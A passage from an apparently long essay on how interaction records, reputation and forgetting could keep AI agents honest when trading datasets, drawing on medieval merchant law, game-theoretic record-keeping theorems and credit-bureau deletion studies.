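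According to Kadens, the idea of a single law for all merchants was largely the work of seventeenth-century English writers. The lawyer John Davies and the merchant Gerard Malynes were part of a struggle over which courts should hear commercial cases. If commercial law was the same in every country, they could argue that it did not belong to the common-law courts. Later lawyers and historians repeated the claim until it looked well established. Edwards and Ogilvie also found no sign of such a law at the Champagne fairs. They cite legal-historical studies, including a 1999 article by Volckart and Mangels, that found no generally accepted set of merchant contract rules in medieval Europe.

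The dates in the 1990 paper are doubtful too. Kadens writes that trade before about 1150 was small-scale and that most traders sold directly to consumers. In northern Europe, goods and payment nearly always changed hands at the same time, which left little for a court to enforce. A merchants' code therefore seems unlikely to have governed most of Europe's commercial dealings by 1100.

Merchants did have special procedures, and their practices did influence the law over time. Dyble objects only when writers treat this long, open-ended process as proof that a complete body of law existed at a particular moment. Kadens (2004), in *Order within Law, Variety within Custom*, accepts that merchants had their own customs but argues that these operated within a framework of public police power and might have failed to regulate commerce without it.

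The model does not need a uniform law, because a judge at a single fair only has to recognise cheating. Differences between local rules and judges become a problem when a record made in one place has to be acted on in another. In 1299 the wardens of Champagne asked the lord mayor of London to arrest a Florentine who, they said, owed 1,600 livres. The mayor heard the merchant's side and decided that he owed nothing. Neither authority had to accept the other's verdict, and the wardens responded by threatening to ban London's merchants from the fairs.

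### Letters among the Maghribi traders

The Maghribi traders seem at first to be a better test of enforcement by reputation. They were Jewish merchants who did business across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century and had to entrust goods to agents in distant ports. Many of their letters survived in the storeroom of a Cairo synagogue.

In *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989), the economist Avner Greif argued that these traders formed a coalition. Members employed one another as agents, used letters to spread news of any agent who cheated, and then all refused to employ the offender. They had no central record-keeper, because the letters carried the information. Milgrom and colleagues cite Greif's work as evidence that a simpler reputation system had worked before the law merchant, and suggest that formal judges became necessary as trading communities grew.

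In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* (2012), Edwards and Ogilvie argued that none of Greif's examples showed such a coalition in action, and that the traders used courts to enforce agreements with their agents. Some of the merchants belonged to a network of trusted associates, but it was not exclusive and had no clear membership. Greif replied in the same year that many of the court cases they cited did not involve long-distance trade, and that courts played only a marginal part in keeping agents honest.

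The historian Jessica Goldberg studied many of the letters for *Trade and Institutions in the Medieval Mediterranean* (2012), and her findings do not fully support either side. Merchants watched one another, wrote about what they saw and lost business if they got a bad reputation. But they traded within legal forms of partnership and agency, and she doubts that a closed group organised collective punishment.

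In all three accounts, news about a merchant's conduct travelled by letter and affected his prospects. The accounts differ on whether that news could keep agents honest with little help from courts. If it could, the Maghribis would be a precedent for enforcement by records alone.

### Communities alongside courts

If merchants had both reputations and courts, historians cannot easily measure what either would have achieved alone. Masten and Prüfer (2014) use a model to compare enforcement by a community with enforcement by courts. They find that the two tend to support honest dealing in different kinds of transaction, and that the existence of courts makes community enforcement less effective. One possible reason for the second result is that a trader shut out by his community can still do business with outsiders if a court will enforce the bargain, so exclusion does him less harm.

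Masten and Prüfer use their model to help explain why the law merchant first spread and later gave way to the state. They start by asking how merchants governed their affairs without state enforcement, but if Edwards and Ogilvie are right, merchants at Champagne had state enforcement. Still, their result is a reason not to conclude too much from the fairs in either direction. Reputation might have mattered more at Champagne if there had been no courts, but historians cannot tell from a place where courts were always available.

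### The model without its example

Historical evidence can show whether the Champagne fairs met the assumptions of Theorem 3, but it cannot refute the theorem, which follows from those assumptions. The fairs did not meet the most important one, because their judges could seize goods and imprison debtors. The fairs are therefore not evidence that a record is enough without coercion, and neither the English fair courts nor the Maghribi letters clearly provide that evidence.

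The fairs are still a useful example of a mixed system. Officials registered debts when the parties made them, forced debtors to pay while they were within reach, and relied partly on the value of future trade once debtors were out of reach. The dataset sale shows how seizure and future trade can work together. The seller would refuse to pay damages of 5 because its future trade was worth only 3.96. If a court could also seize assets worth 2 after a refusal, the seller would lose 5.96 by refusing, so it would pay.

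Coercion matters most for a seller whose delta is 0, because no record can deter that seller. Cheating in the sale gains the seller 2, so it stops being profitable if the buyer can claim assets worth at least that much. The wardens could find such assets in a merchant's stall. An AI instance that ends with the sale leaves no assets to seize, so its operator would have to deposit the money with a third party before the sale.

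## What must an entry say about an interaction?

The law merchant could answer a query in one word because he had already heard the dispute and decided who was at fault. An interaction log without a judge contains only what the agents did, and that can mislead a reader. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that refuses to be honest with a known cheat takes the same action as one that cheats an honest partner, so a list of each agent's own actions shows no difference between them.

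Suppose four agents, W, X, Y and Z, trade datasets, and each can see only such a list for its current partner:

1. W sells X a file of invented prices, and X pays for it. W's list now contains the entry "cheated".
2. Y meets W, sees the entry and refuses to be honest. W expects this and cheats too, so both get 0. Y's list now also contains the entry "cheated".
3. Z meets Y and sees the same entry that Y saw on W's list. If Z treats Y as a cheat, Y suffers for having punished W, and Z gets an entry of its own.

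Y could have avoided an entry on its list by dealing honestly with W, at a loss of l. But if every agent did that, W would lose nothing by having an entry, so the threat of one would not have deterred W. Z also cannot forgive Y and still punish W, because their entries are identical.

### Three kinds of record

*Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2021) shows which records avoid this problem. In its model, players from a very large population meet at random, and each sees only the partner's record. After every interaction, each player stays in the game with a fixed probability, which serves as delta, and newcomers with empty records replace those who leave. Records can also contain errors.

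They distinguish records by what a new entry can depend on:

| Record | What a new entry can depend on | Y's entry after meeting W |
|---|---|---|
| **First-order** | The holder's existing record and its own action | Cheated |
| **Second-order** | The same, plus the partner's action | Cheated a partner that also cheated |
| **Interdependent** | The same, plus the partner's record at the time | Cheated a partner that also cheated and had a bad record |

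Clark and colleagues give eBay and Amazon Marketplace as examples of first-order systems, because users there learn nothing about how a partner's past partners behaved. Airbnb provides a form of second-order information, because users can look up the feedback that a partner's past partners received.

### Judging a dealing by both sides' actions

Theorem 2 in the 2021 paper shows that second-order records are enough to support honesty in any prisoner's dilemma. As lives get longer and errors rarer, the share of honest actions can get arbitrarily close to 1, and the equilibrium is strict.

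The proof gives each player a standing, a label of good or bad that anyone can compute from the record. Everyone starts in good standing. Two players in good standing are honest with each other, and if either is in bad standing, both cheat. The outcome of a dealing then determines what happens to a player who was in good standing:

| The player | The partner | The player's new standing |
|---|---|---|
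| Was honest | Was honest | Good |
| Cheated | Cheated | Good |
| Cheated | Was honest | Bad |
| Was honest | Cheated | Bad |

The second row solves Y's problem because it shows that W cheated too, so Y keeps its good standing. Under these strategies, only a player in bad standing cheats a partner in good standing, so W's cheating shows that W was in bad standing. Nobody therefore has to look up W's record to see that Y's refusal was justified.

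The last row is harsh because X, the first victim, also loses good standing. Clark and colleagues wrote the rule for games in general, where players may need a reason to punish. In the prisoner's dilemma, anyone who expects to be cheated already does better by cheating back, so a record-keeper could drop the last row and leave X in good standing. The law merchant likewise enters nothing against a victim.

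Adjusted tit for tat needs more than a second-order record, because an offender must deal honestly while its next partner cheats it as punishment. That partner's entry then reads "cheated an honest partner", just as the offender's did after the original offence. Only the offender's earlier record can show that the second act was a punishment. A strategy in which both sides cheat during a punishment needs only a simpler record.

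The order of entries can matter too. In one version of the proof, bad standing is permanent, so over a very long life a recording error would eventually put almost every player in bad standing. Clark and colleagues address this by dividing each player's dealings into separate threads, for example every tenth dealing, and letting an entry affect only later dealings in its own thread. A reader must then know where in the sequence each entry belongs. In earlier work they used strategies that only counted entries, and the results were similar but slightly more complicated.

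### Why a list of the holder's own actions can fail completely

If g is at least as large as l, no first-order record supports any honesty in a strict equilibrium, however long and accurate the record is and however much the players care about the future (Theorem 4).

With a first-order record, cheating leaves the same entry whoever the partner was, so it lowers the player's future payoff by the same amount, F. The immediate gain from cheating is g if the partner is honest and l if the partner cheats, because in that case the player gets 0 instead of −l. A player should therefore cheat whenever the immediate gain is larger than F.

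Now suppose two players with identical records meet. In a strict equilibrium they must act alike, so there are two cases:

- If both are honest, F must be larger than g. It is then also larger than l, so a player with this record is honest even with a partner who is about to cheat.
- If both cheat, l must be larger than F. So is g, and a player with this record cheats everyone.

In both cases the player treats all partners alike. This is true whatever the player's own record, so how others treat a player doesn't depend on that player's record. Cheating therefore brings no later penalty, and everyone cheats.

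This theorem applies to the dataset sale with g = 2 and l = 1.5, so a complete and accurate list of each agent's past actions would not make either side honest. The law merchant's one-word answer could make them honest at a delta of about 0.67, because his judgment took both sides' actions into account.

### When being cheated costs more than cheating gains

If l is larger than g, F can lie between the two. A player then does better by being honest with honest partners and cheating those who cheat. Clark and colleagues call such a player a "preciprocator" because it returns the treatment it expects to receive.

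First-order records can now support honesty, but only for some payoffs. By Theorem 5, the share of honest actions can approach 1 if g is less than 1 or l is greater than g + g², and otherwise everyone always cheats. The theorem covers strict equilibria that are also "coordination-proof", meaning that two partners never settle for one outcome when another that is also self-enforcing given their records would be better for both.

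| g | l | Can first-order records support honesty? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | Yes, because g is below 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | No, because g is not below 1 and l is not above 2 |
| 1 | 2.5 | Yes, because l is above 2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | No, because g is above l |

The condition g + g² comes from two limits on the make-up of the population. Let p be the share of preciprocators and s the share of "supercooperators", who are honest with everyone, including partners about to cheat them. The rest always cheat.

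A player who always cheats earns 1 + g from each supercooperator and nothing from anyone else, for an average of s × (1 + g). If that average were 1 or more, newcomers would do best to always cheat. So s must be less than 1/(1 + g).

The second limit is on how much an entry for cheating can harm its holder. Preciprocators pick up such an entry whenever they meet a cheat, so a heavy penalty on each entry also falls on the players who punish cheats. Clark and colleagues combine these players' incentives with the requirement that the population's mix of records stays constant, and find that p + s × (l − g) must be greater than g.

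Without supercooperators, the left-hand side is p, which cannot exceed 1, so g must be below 1. If s rises towards its limit of 1/(1 + g) and everyone else is a preciprocator, the left-hand side approaches l/(1 + g). This is greater than g only if l is greater than g + g².

In the equilibrium that Clark and colleagues construct for g of 1 or more, supercooperators, who let cheats exploit them, help to keep others honest. Preciprocators stop being honest with a player once its entries for cheating reach a fixed limit, and after that only supercooperators are honest with it. A player far from the limit may leave the game before reaching it, so it will risk an entry to avoid being cheated. A player one entry away has more to lose, so it accepts a loss of l to avoid that last entry. This slows the rate at which players join the group that always cheats. The remaining players then meet fewer cheats,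 so they collect fewer entries for punishing them.

A data seller in this position would deliver accurate prices to a buyer it knew to be a cheat, because it could not risk another bad entry. The record-keeper would rely on its most vulnerable members to tolerate being cheated.

The negative half of Theorem 5, unlike Theorem 4, requires that the record can show an honest action as cheating. Without such errors, honesty can sometimes survive at g = 1 and l = 1.5, because nobody has ever cheated and so nobody has to punish.

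### Agents that can decline a deal

Y could only be honest or cheat when it met W. A real buyer can usually walk away, which removes much of the difficulty.

Agents could also have a third action, declining, which ends the interaction and gives both sides 0. An agent that declines an honest partner gives up the 1 it would have earned, so it has no reason to decline a good deal and blame the partner's past. The record-keeper can therefore ignore every refusal, justified or not, and record only cheating.

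Clark and colleagues call an action of this kind an "unprofitable punishment". Theorem 3 sets three conditions for it:

- The partner must do worse when it faces the punishment, even with its best reply, than under mutual honesty.
- A player must not gain by using the punishment on an honest partner.
- When the partner makes its best reply to the punishment, the player must prefer punishing to being honest.

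If such an action exists, and the game also has a strict equilibrium in which both players do the same thing, first-order records can support honesty. Declining meets these conditions in the simple case that the theorem's corollary covers, but the equilibrium is strict only if an agent does slightly better by declining than by preparing for a deal that its partner then declines. The effort of preparing an unwanted file would be enough to make that difference.

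In the dataset sale with g = 2 and l = 1.5, a list of each agent's own actions was useless when agents could only be honest or cheat. If agents can also decline to deal and the record has no errors, they can refuse forever to deal with anyone who has cheated. This threat is as strong as permanent punishment between two fixed partners, so honesty is an equilibrium if delta is at least g/(1 + g), or about 0.67.

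The same reasoning bears on an old argument about whether self-interest can explain why people enforce cooperation. Clark and colleagues cite researchers, including Robert Boyd, who say it cannot, partly because observers struggle to tell a deserved punishment from an ordinary offence. Nicolas Baumard and Francesco Guala reply that people mostly avoid cheats and seldom punish them. The theorem supports their reply, because avoidance requires much less of observers.

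This result is a good reason to let AI agents refuse a deal without explanation. But they must refuse before either side has committed. Once the buyer has paid, a seller that "declines" to deliver has taken the buyer's money. Declining must also be worth less than an honest deal. If the market price doubles after the two sides agree, the seller gains by backing out, and this should count as cheating in the record. So the log must show when the agreement became binding.

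An agent that can't refuse to deal with a known cheat can punish it by cheating it and visibly giving up some of its own payoff. This works if l, the loss from being honest with a cheat, is larger than g, the gain from cheating an honest partner, and the amount given up is between the two. Suppose g = 1, l = 1.5 and the agent gives up 1.25. Doing this to an honest partner would leave the agent with 0.75 instead of 1, so it has no reason to. Against a cheat, it loses 1.25 instead of 1.5. The record then needs to show only the agent's own action and the amount it gave up.

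### When one side moves first

These theorems assume that both players act before fully seeing what the other has done. Clark and colleagues point out that if a player can "jump the gun" by acting first, honesty is impossible in any strict equilibrium with first- or second-order records.

A buyer in bad standing, having resold data it promised to keep private, pays for a new file before the seller decides whether to deliver it. The seller's entry will show honesty on both sides if it delivers, but will show that it cheated an honest partner if it keeps the money. The seller therefore delivers, as it would to any buyer who had paid, and the buyer suffers no penalty for its bad standing.

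An interdependent record solves this, because the entry can depend on the buyer's standing at the time of payment. The strategies behind Theorem 2 then work whatever the order of moves.

The problem arises only if both sides can cheat. If the buyer pays in advance and can do no harm with the file, only the seller can cheat. Clark and colleagues' results for one-sided incentive problems suggest that a count of the seller's failures is then enough. Buyers deal with any seller whose count is below some limit and refuse the rest. This fits the simplest sales under x402. If the buyer promises not to resell the data, it can cheat too, and the record must contain more than that count.

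### Earlier results and what they assume

Economists had proved that records can support cooperation long before 2021, but they assumed richer records, weaker forms of equilibrium or fewer errors.

In Kandori (1992), *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, each agent carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, and a systematic rule revises it. The community can then achieve any mutually beneficial outcome. Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite proved a similar result in 1995 with labels they called status. As Ahn and Suominen (1999) describe these models in *Word-of-Mouth Communication and Community Enforcement*, a player's next label depends on both players' labels and actions. They note that something must keep the labels up to date, and suggest a judge like the law merchant or a credit bureau.

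Dal Bó (2007) notes in *Social norms, cooperation and inequality* that the models of Kandori and of Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite both divide society into two groups that trade with each other, and assume that all members of a group earn the same in equilibrium. Kandori also restricts the game in some ways, while Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite use a weaker definition of equilibrium. Clark and colleagues add that Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite's unforgiving strategies do not survive errors. Dal Bó removes the restrictions on the game by letting punishment fall on players who have done nothing wrong, which few traders would accept from a record-keeper.

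Takahashi (2010) instead assumed that players see only their partner's own past actions. He found an equilibrium that sustains cooperation even with errors. This doesn't contradict Theorem 4, because his equilibrium is not strict. His players are indifferent between honesty and cheating after every history, so they are willing to be honest more often with partners who have good records.

This indifference makes the result fragile. According to Awaya (2014), in *Community enforcement with observation costs*, it fails if looking up a partner's past costs anything, because an indifferent player has no use for the information and won't pay for it. Even the law merchant's smallest query fee would therefore be too much. Awaya restores cooperation by letting players talk to each other. An experiment by Kamei, Kobayashi and Tse (2021), *Observability of Partners’ Past Play and Cooperation*, also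 found that information about partners' past play may not raise cooperation by itself. Their estimates suggest that some subjects cheated every time.

Heller and Mohlin (2017), in *Observations on Cooperation*, make a different change. They assume that a few members of the population follow fixed habits whatever the payoffs, and this is enough to destroy Takahashi's equilibrium. Their other agents are extremely patient, see a small random sample of the partner's past dealings and base their action only on that sample. What the sample contains determines when full cooperation is possible:

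| What an agent sees in each sampled dealing | When cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| The partner's own action | g is less than l, with at least two dealings in the sample |
| Only whether both sides were honest | g is less than (l + 1)/2, with at least two dealings |
| Both sides' actions | g is less than (l + 1)/2, with at least two dealings |
| The partner's action, but only if the other side was honest | Every prisoner's dilemma |

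In the first row, agents are honest with a partner whose sample shows no cheating, cheat with some probability if it shows one instance, and always cheat if it shows two or more. This supports honesty at g = 1 and l = 1.5, where Clark and colleagues' Theorem 5 rules it out. Heller and Mohlin allow agents to randomise, while Clark and colleagues require a strict equilibrium, in which a small change in payoffs would not change anyone's choice.

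The second row describes disputes that nobody can resolve. The buyer complains that the prices were stale, the seller denies it, and the log shows only that the sale went wrong. Such a record is still somewhat useful if the gain from cheating is small enough.

The last two rows show that leaving something out can improve a record. Suppose g = 2 and l = 1.5, and agents see both sides' actions. Cheating is worthwhile unless it makes later partners cheat in return with a probability of about g/(1 + l), or 80%. When punishment is that common, an agent that cheated an honest partner was probably an ordinary agent reacting to something bad in that partner's sample. An agent that cheated a partner who also cheated looks like the greater risk, so others cheat it. This punishes the wrong agents, and honesty collapses.

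If the record leaves out every dealing in which the other side cheated, an agent can punish cheats without later partners hearing of it. Clark and colleagues' players avoid the problem differently, by applying a fixed rule of standing to the whole record, and none of them has fixed habits that others must guess at. The better approach for a market of AI agents may depend on how many of them behave oddly for reasons unrelated to their payoffs.

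### Image scoring and standing

Biologists had the same disagreement when explaining why animals and people help strangers who will never repay them. In 1998, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed "image scoring", in which an individual's score rises when it helps somebody and falls when it refuses, and others help those with good scores. This is a first-order record, and it has Y's problem, because an individual loses points for refusing to help someone with a bad score.

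The alternative to image scoring is standing, an idea from the economist Robert Sugden. People lose good standing only by refusing to help somebody who is in good standing, so someone who refuses to help a miser keeps theirs. Karthik Panchanathan and Robert Boyd argued in 2003 that standing can sustain help when people sometimes make mistakes, but image scoring cannot.

The mathematics of giving helps explain why. Suppose each of two partners can give up 1 unit to provide the other with 3. Helping takes the same 1 unit whatever the other does, so g and l are equal. Mutual help leaves each partner with a net gain of 2, and as a fraction of that gain, g and l are both 0.5. Clark and colleagues observe that g always equals l in exchanges of gifts, so these exchanges fall under Theorem 4.

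Observers do need less information for image scoring. They need to know only who helped and who refused, whereas standing also requires them to know the standing of the person refused, which depends on that person's earlier dealings with others. This was a serious objection to standing when the record was gossip. It is weaker for AI agents because a computer can store each side's standing at the start of a dealing.

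### The fields of an entry for the dataset sale

An entry about the sale should contain enough information for a later partner, or a record-keeper acting for that partner, to tell cheating from a justified refusal. The signed message a buyer sends under x402 provides some of that information.

| Field | What it is for | In the x402 message? |
|---|---|---|
| **What each side promised** | Without the terms, nobody can say whether a file of old prices was cheating | The amount and the details of the request |
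| **What the seller delivered** | Establishes the seller's action | No |
| **What the buyer did** | Establishes the buyer's action | The payment, but no later conduct such as resale |
| **Who withdrew, and when** | Separates declining from cheating | No |
| **Each side's standing at the time** | Shows whether a refusal was justified | No |
| **The time or order of the dealing** | Places the entry in the holder's history | The time |

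An entry doesn't need the standing field if agents can freely decline before committing themselves, or if both act at the same time. It needs the field when one side moves first and both can cheat, as in a sale where the buyer pays in advance and is barred from reselling.

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for tracing what software does, has conventions for logging AI agents. In 2025 these had fields for the agent's name and identifier, the model, the conversation, the tools the agent called and any errors. Developers could also choose to store the messages and the results of tool calls. A trace can therefore hold the raw evidence of a sale, including the file. But the conventions were designed to help developers find faults in their own systems, and they had no standard field for the terms of a deal, a verdict on whether each side kept them, or the reason for a refusal. Operators can add their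 own fields, though one operator's agents may not understand fields that another operator has added.

Readers also need a way to notice missing entries. In *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, Pei (2025) studies players who can erase entries from their records before meeting their next partner. The partner cannot tell how long a player has been in the game. Because players can always return to their previous record, their prospects never get worse. Honesty is worthwhile only when it improves those prospects substantially, which can happen only a limited number of times. Over a long enough life, such players almost never cooperate. Numbering each holder's dealings in sequence would at least reveal the gaps.

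Finally, the standing field needs a date. Suppose Y refuses W on Monday because of a bad entry, and W clears its name on Tuesday. Anyone who checks W's record on Wednesday will find nothing wrong and may conclude that Y refused an honest partner. The law merchant's procedure contains a remedy, since both partners learned who had queried and what the answer was. If the log keeps that answer with the time of the query, Y can prove that it saw a bad entry before refusing W.

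## How much history must be kept, and when should it be forgotten?

A log with a dated entry for every dealing soon becomes long, but a partner may need very little of it. The law merchant kept traders honest by telling them only whether a partner had an unpaid judgment. Money is another very short summary of the past, and most economies rely on it.

### Money as a record

Kocherlakota (1998), in *The Technological Role of Fiat Money*, imagines that John has apples and wants bananas, while Paul wants apples but has no bananas. Paul pays John for the apples, and John uses the money to buy bananas from George. The money is useless in itself, but it shows George that John has already given something up for somebody else. If George could look up everything John had ever given and received, he could give John the bananas without asking for money.

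In his general argument, Kocherlakota takes any economy that uses money, replaces the money with a full history of transactions that everyone can see, and gives nobody any new power to enforce promises. People can then keep an imaginary balance for each person, which rises when that person gives and falls when they receive, and treat it as they used to treat money. Everyone can end up with the same goods as before. He concludes that money's only technological role is to record past transactions.

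Money replaces a full history perfectly in Kocherlakota's version of the turnpike model, but only to a very limited extent in models where people search for trading partners at random.

A full history can also do harm. In one of Kocherlakota's examples, an insurer that sees all of a customer's medical purchases works out that he has an inherited risk of heart disease and refuses to cover him. His bank balance would not have revealed the risk.

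A balance does not record what happened in each dealing, which is a serious gap in the dataset sale. The seller's balance rises by the same amount whether the prices in the file are correct or invented, so after a thousand sales a cheat and an honest seller look alike. Paul could inspect the apples before he paid, but the buyer of a file often cannot check it until later. Money shows that the buyer can pay, but the buyer needs some other record to judge the seller.

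A cash balance also cannot fall below zero, so a trader with no money may be a newcomer or may owe damages to many others. The law merchant's records distinguish the two, because an unpaid judgment is in effect a debt attached to the trader's name.

Money can support more efficient trade than a record that goes back only a limited time, according to a 2015 result by the economist Tom Wiseman, cited in *Community Enforcement of Trust* (Bhaskar and Thomas, 2018). This is plausible, since a trader can keep money long after a record-keeper has deleted the sale that earned it.

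### Why permanent entries punish honest traders

Suppose every bad entry counts forever, and 1% of honest deliveries are recorded as bad by mistake, perhaps because a fault corrupted the file in transit. After 100 deliveries each, about 37% of honest sellers (0.99^100) would still be in good standing. After 500, 0.7% would. An honest seller that makes 1,000 deliveries in a day would have about a one in 23,000 chance of ending its first day with a clean record.

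The usual remedy is a fixed term of punishment, after which the entry no longer counts. In adjusted tit for tat, the term is one dealing. Clark and colleagues note that letting people return to good standing also gives those in bad standing a reason to follow the rules in the meantime.

Exclusion must last long enough to deter cheating, but be short enough to leave most honest participants in good standing at any one time. Bhaskar and Thomas's model gives formulas for both limits when only one side can cheat. In their main example, a borrower may default on purpose or, with a small probability lambda, because she cannot repay. Nobody else can tell which, so either kind of default shuts her out of borrowing for K periods.

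In the dataset sale, the seller takes the borrower's place, and lambda is the chance that an honest delivery produces a bad entry. Let V be what good standing is worth to the seller. A seller that has just been shut out must wait K periods to get it back, so its prospects are worth only delta^K × V. Cheating gains the seller g now. It also turns a lambda chance of being shut out into a certainty, so the seller stays honest if

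g ≤ delta × (1 − lambda) × (1 − delta^K) × V

where V = 1/(1 − delta × (1 − lambda + lambda × delta^K)).

The share of honest sellers in good standing settles at 1/(1 + lambda × K), because for every seller in good standing there are lambda × K sellers serving a term. With a delta of 0.8 and a 1% error rate, the formulas give these figures:

| Term K, in dealings | Largest g that the term deters | Honest sellers in good standing |
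|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 99% |
| 2 | 1.41 | 98% |
| 3 | 1.90 | 97% |
| 4 | 2.28 | 96% |
| 10 | 3.41 | 91% |
| 100 | 3.81 | 50% |

With g = 2, a term of three dealings is slightly too short and four is enough. A term of 100 would shut out half the honest sellers at any one time, and would be useful only against much larger temptations.

Errors make both limits harder to meet. If 10% of honest deliveries produce a bad entry, the term must rise to six dealings, and only about 63% of honest sellers are in good standing. Even permanent exclusion fails if the error rate is above about one in six, because a seller that expects to lose its good standing soon anyway has little reason to protect it. A record-keeper in this position should spend its money on better checks before considering longer punishments.

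The model allows only one dealing per period, so it does not fit an agent that sells quickly. Losing four later sales will not deter an agent that can cheat 1,000 buyers before anyone complains, so the record-keeper would have to set how long a record is kept by the value of the trade the agent would lose.

### When buyers can see the end of a term

A fixed term also needs buyers willing to enforce it. A buyer cares about the file it is buying and has no interest in punishing the seller for what the seller did to someone else. It will therefore buy from a seller with a bad entry if that seller is likely to be honest this time.

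Suppose the record-keeper deletes each entry after K periods but until then shows buyers everything, including the dates. A seller whose only bad entry will disappear after today has exactly as much to lose by cheating today as a seller with a clean record, so it will be honest. Buyers can see this and will deal with the seller, which makes the punishment one period shorter. A seller whose bad entry has two periods left is now in the same position, so buyers will deal with that seller too, and the argument repeats until no punishment is left.

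Bhaskar and Thomas prove that with detailed records of any fixed length, lenders never lend and borrowers never repay. The result covers every equilibrium that survives small random changes in the players' payoffs. They exclude other equilibria as unrealistic because those rely on players being indifferent between their choices, as Takahashi's equilibrium does.

Records that go back forever avoid the problem. The community can adopt a rule that cheating during a punishment term brings no further penalty. A seller serving a term would then cheat anyone who trusted it, so buyers stay away. This works only if readers can see the whole history, because they need to tell whether each offence happened during an earlier term.

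If records must be limited, Bhaskar and Thomas propose showing buyers only whether a seller has had any bad entry in the last K periods. A buyer then cannot tell a seller whose bad entry is about to expire from one that cheated yesterday. The difference matters because a new offence restarts the K periods, which does little to deter a seller that still has most of them left to serve.

With g = 2, a delta of 0.8, a 1% error rate and a term of four, only sellers in the last period of their term would be honest. In the long run, equal numbers of sellers are in each period of a term, so a buyer that trusts a seller with a bad flag has a one in four chance of an honest delivery. With l = 1.5, the buyer's expected payoff is 0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 1.5, or about −0.88, so it does better to refuse. With a term of four, the flag works if l is more than a third.

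If the victim's loss is smaller than that, some buyers will take the chance. A longer term can stop them, because it adds more sellers with a reason to cheat. Bhaskar and Thomas also find an equilibrium with the shorter term in which buyers sometimes deal with flagged sellers. Many of these sellers cheat and start their terms again, so the flagged group contains more recent offenders and other buyers become more cautious. This is good for sellers, but buyers may earn little because so many sellers have bad flags.

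Another option is to charge sellers a small fee to propose a deal. A flagged seller has more to gain from a deal if it plans to cheat than if it plans to be honest, so buyers have good reason to distrust any flagged seller that proposes one.

These results depend on buyers not knowing when the offence took place, which would be hard to ensure among AI agents even if the record-keeper left out the dates. A buyer's program could check a seller's flag every day, note when it turned bad and work out when it would clear. A query fee of a hundredth of a cent would hardly discourage this. The record-keeper could instead answer only queries tied to a proposed deal, although buyers might still share the answers with one another.

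### What happened when credit bureaus deleted bad entries

Of the 113 countries that had credit bureaus in January 2007, over 90% limited how long the bureaus could report negative information, according to a passage from Elul and Gottardi quoted by the American Economic Association. In the United States, federal law requires bureaus to remove a bankruptcy after ten years and other adverse entries after seven.

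Musto (2004), in *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?*, used this rule to measure the effect of deleting an entry. The law fixes the date of removal, so the date does not depend on what the person did that year. Musto obtained files from the credit bureau Experian for 44,353 people whose reports in July 1994 showed a bankruptcy under Chapter 7, the procedure that cancels most debts. He also had files for 20,000 people without a bankruptcy on their reports. He compared changes in the tenth year after the court cancelled the debts, when the entry disappeared, with changes in other years.

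The people who gained most had otherwise good reports. Those whose credit scores had been between the 40th and 50th percentiles of people without a bankruptcy moved ahead of a further 19% of those without one. For people between the 33rd and 50th percentiles, credit card limits rose by about $1,800 more than the trend. People with the lowest scores gained almost nothing. Since removing the information changed what lenders offered, they evidently had no other good source for it.

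Musto then followed people whose entry had been removed by April 1996. In September 1997 their scores were lower than their 1994 scores would have predicted. They owed about $8,200 more than expected and were more likely to be behind on a payment. He calls the removal "market efficiency in reverse", because lenders had given credit they would have refused with full information.

This shows that the old bankruptcies still helped to predict default, but not that bureaus should report them forever. Musto suggests that the prospect of a clean report may encourage people to borrow carefully in the years before the removal. It may also make them more willing to file for bankruptcy. His comparison could not measure either effect.

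*Should Defaults Be Forgotten?*, a working paper first published in 2012, studied a change that cut how long bureaus kept bad entries, from an average of three and a half years to exactly three. Banks tightened their lending standards, and borrowers whose entries disappeared sooner defaulted more often. A later version also found that longer retention reduced default. The two versions appear to disagree about access to credit. The earlier one reports that borrowers got more credit under the shorter period, while the later one reports that longer retention increased their access.

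The later version adds that fewer than 27% of people defaulted again within two years of the removal, whichever rule applied to them. Either most of them had never been especially risky, or a clean record made them more careful.

Elul and Gottardi (2014), in *Bankruptcy*, model lending to entrepreneurs who differ in quality and can choose how hard to work. If lenders will forget a default, an entrepreneur has less reason to avoid one. But after a default, an entrepreneur with a bad reputation has little left to protect. Deleting the record of the default restores the entrepreneur's reputation, which renews the incentive to work hard.

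According to a summary from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, *Bankruptcy* finds that some forgetting is best when borrowers are patient, have strong enough incentives and are of reasonable average quality, and when the output lost through low effort is not too large. But a government has to impose the forgetting, because no lender would willingly agree to forget, as Elul and Gottardi put it in the 2007 version.

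Jansen, Nagel and colleagues (2022), in *Data and Welfare in Credit Markets*, estimated that removing bankruptcy entries benefited former bankrupts substantially but lowered total welfare modestly. Elul and Gottardi observe that countries where bureaus never delete defaults tend to have less credit. This is weak evidence for forgetting, since those countries may differ in many other ways.

The credit studies measure how an entry's age affected people who mostly borrowed for themselves, under laws that rarely changed. They don't justify a retention period of ten years, or three, for the record of a data seller that makes thousands of sales a day. They suggest that deleting an entry can change how partners treat the record's holder almost at once, and that market participants may lend or trade too freely as a result.

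### Agents whose old entries describe different software

Storage is so cheap that a record-keeper for AI agents need never delete anything to save space. It could keep the full log for settling disputes and correcting errors, and show partners only a flag. Making others forget would be harder. Musto points out that American law restricts only what credit bureaus report. A lender that was a creditor in a bankruptcy twelve years ago can apparently still use its own files to refuse the borrower credit. Every agent that buys a dataset can likewise keep its own copy of the log, and Elul and Gottardi's result suggests that few would delete it voluntarily.

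Entries about agents can also go out of date much faster than entries about people. An operator can replace the model behind a seller overnight, or rewrite its instructions, and keep trading under the same name. The old entries then describe software that no longer runs.

Suppose a seller made 1,000 sales with its old model, of which 10 went wrong, and has made 100 with a new one, of which 10 went wrong. Its combined failure rate is 1.8%, but the rate with the new model is 10%. A buyer that sees only the combined rate will trust the seller far too much. If the two models' records were swapped, the combined rate would make a much-improved seller look worse than it is.

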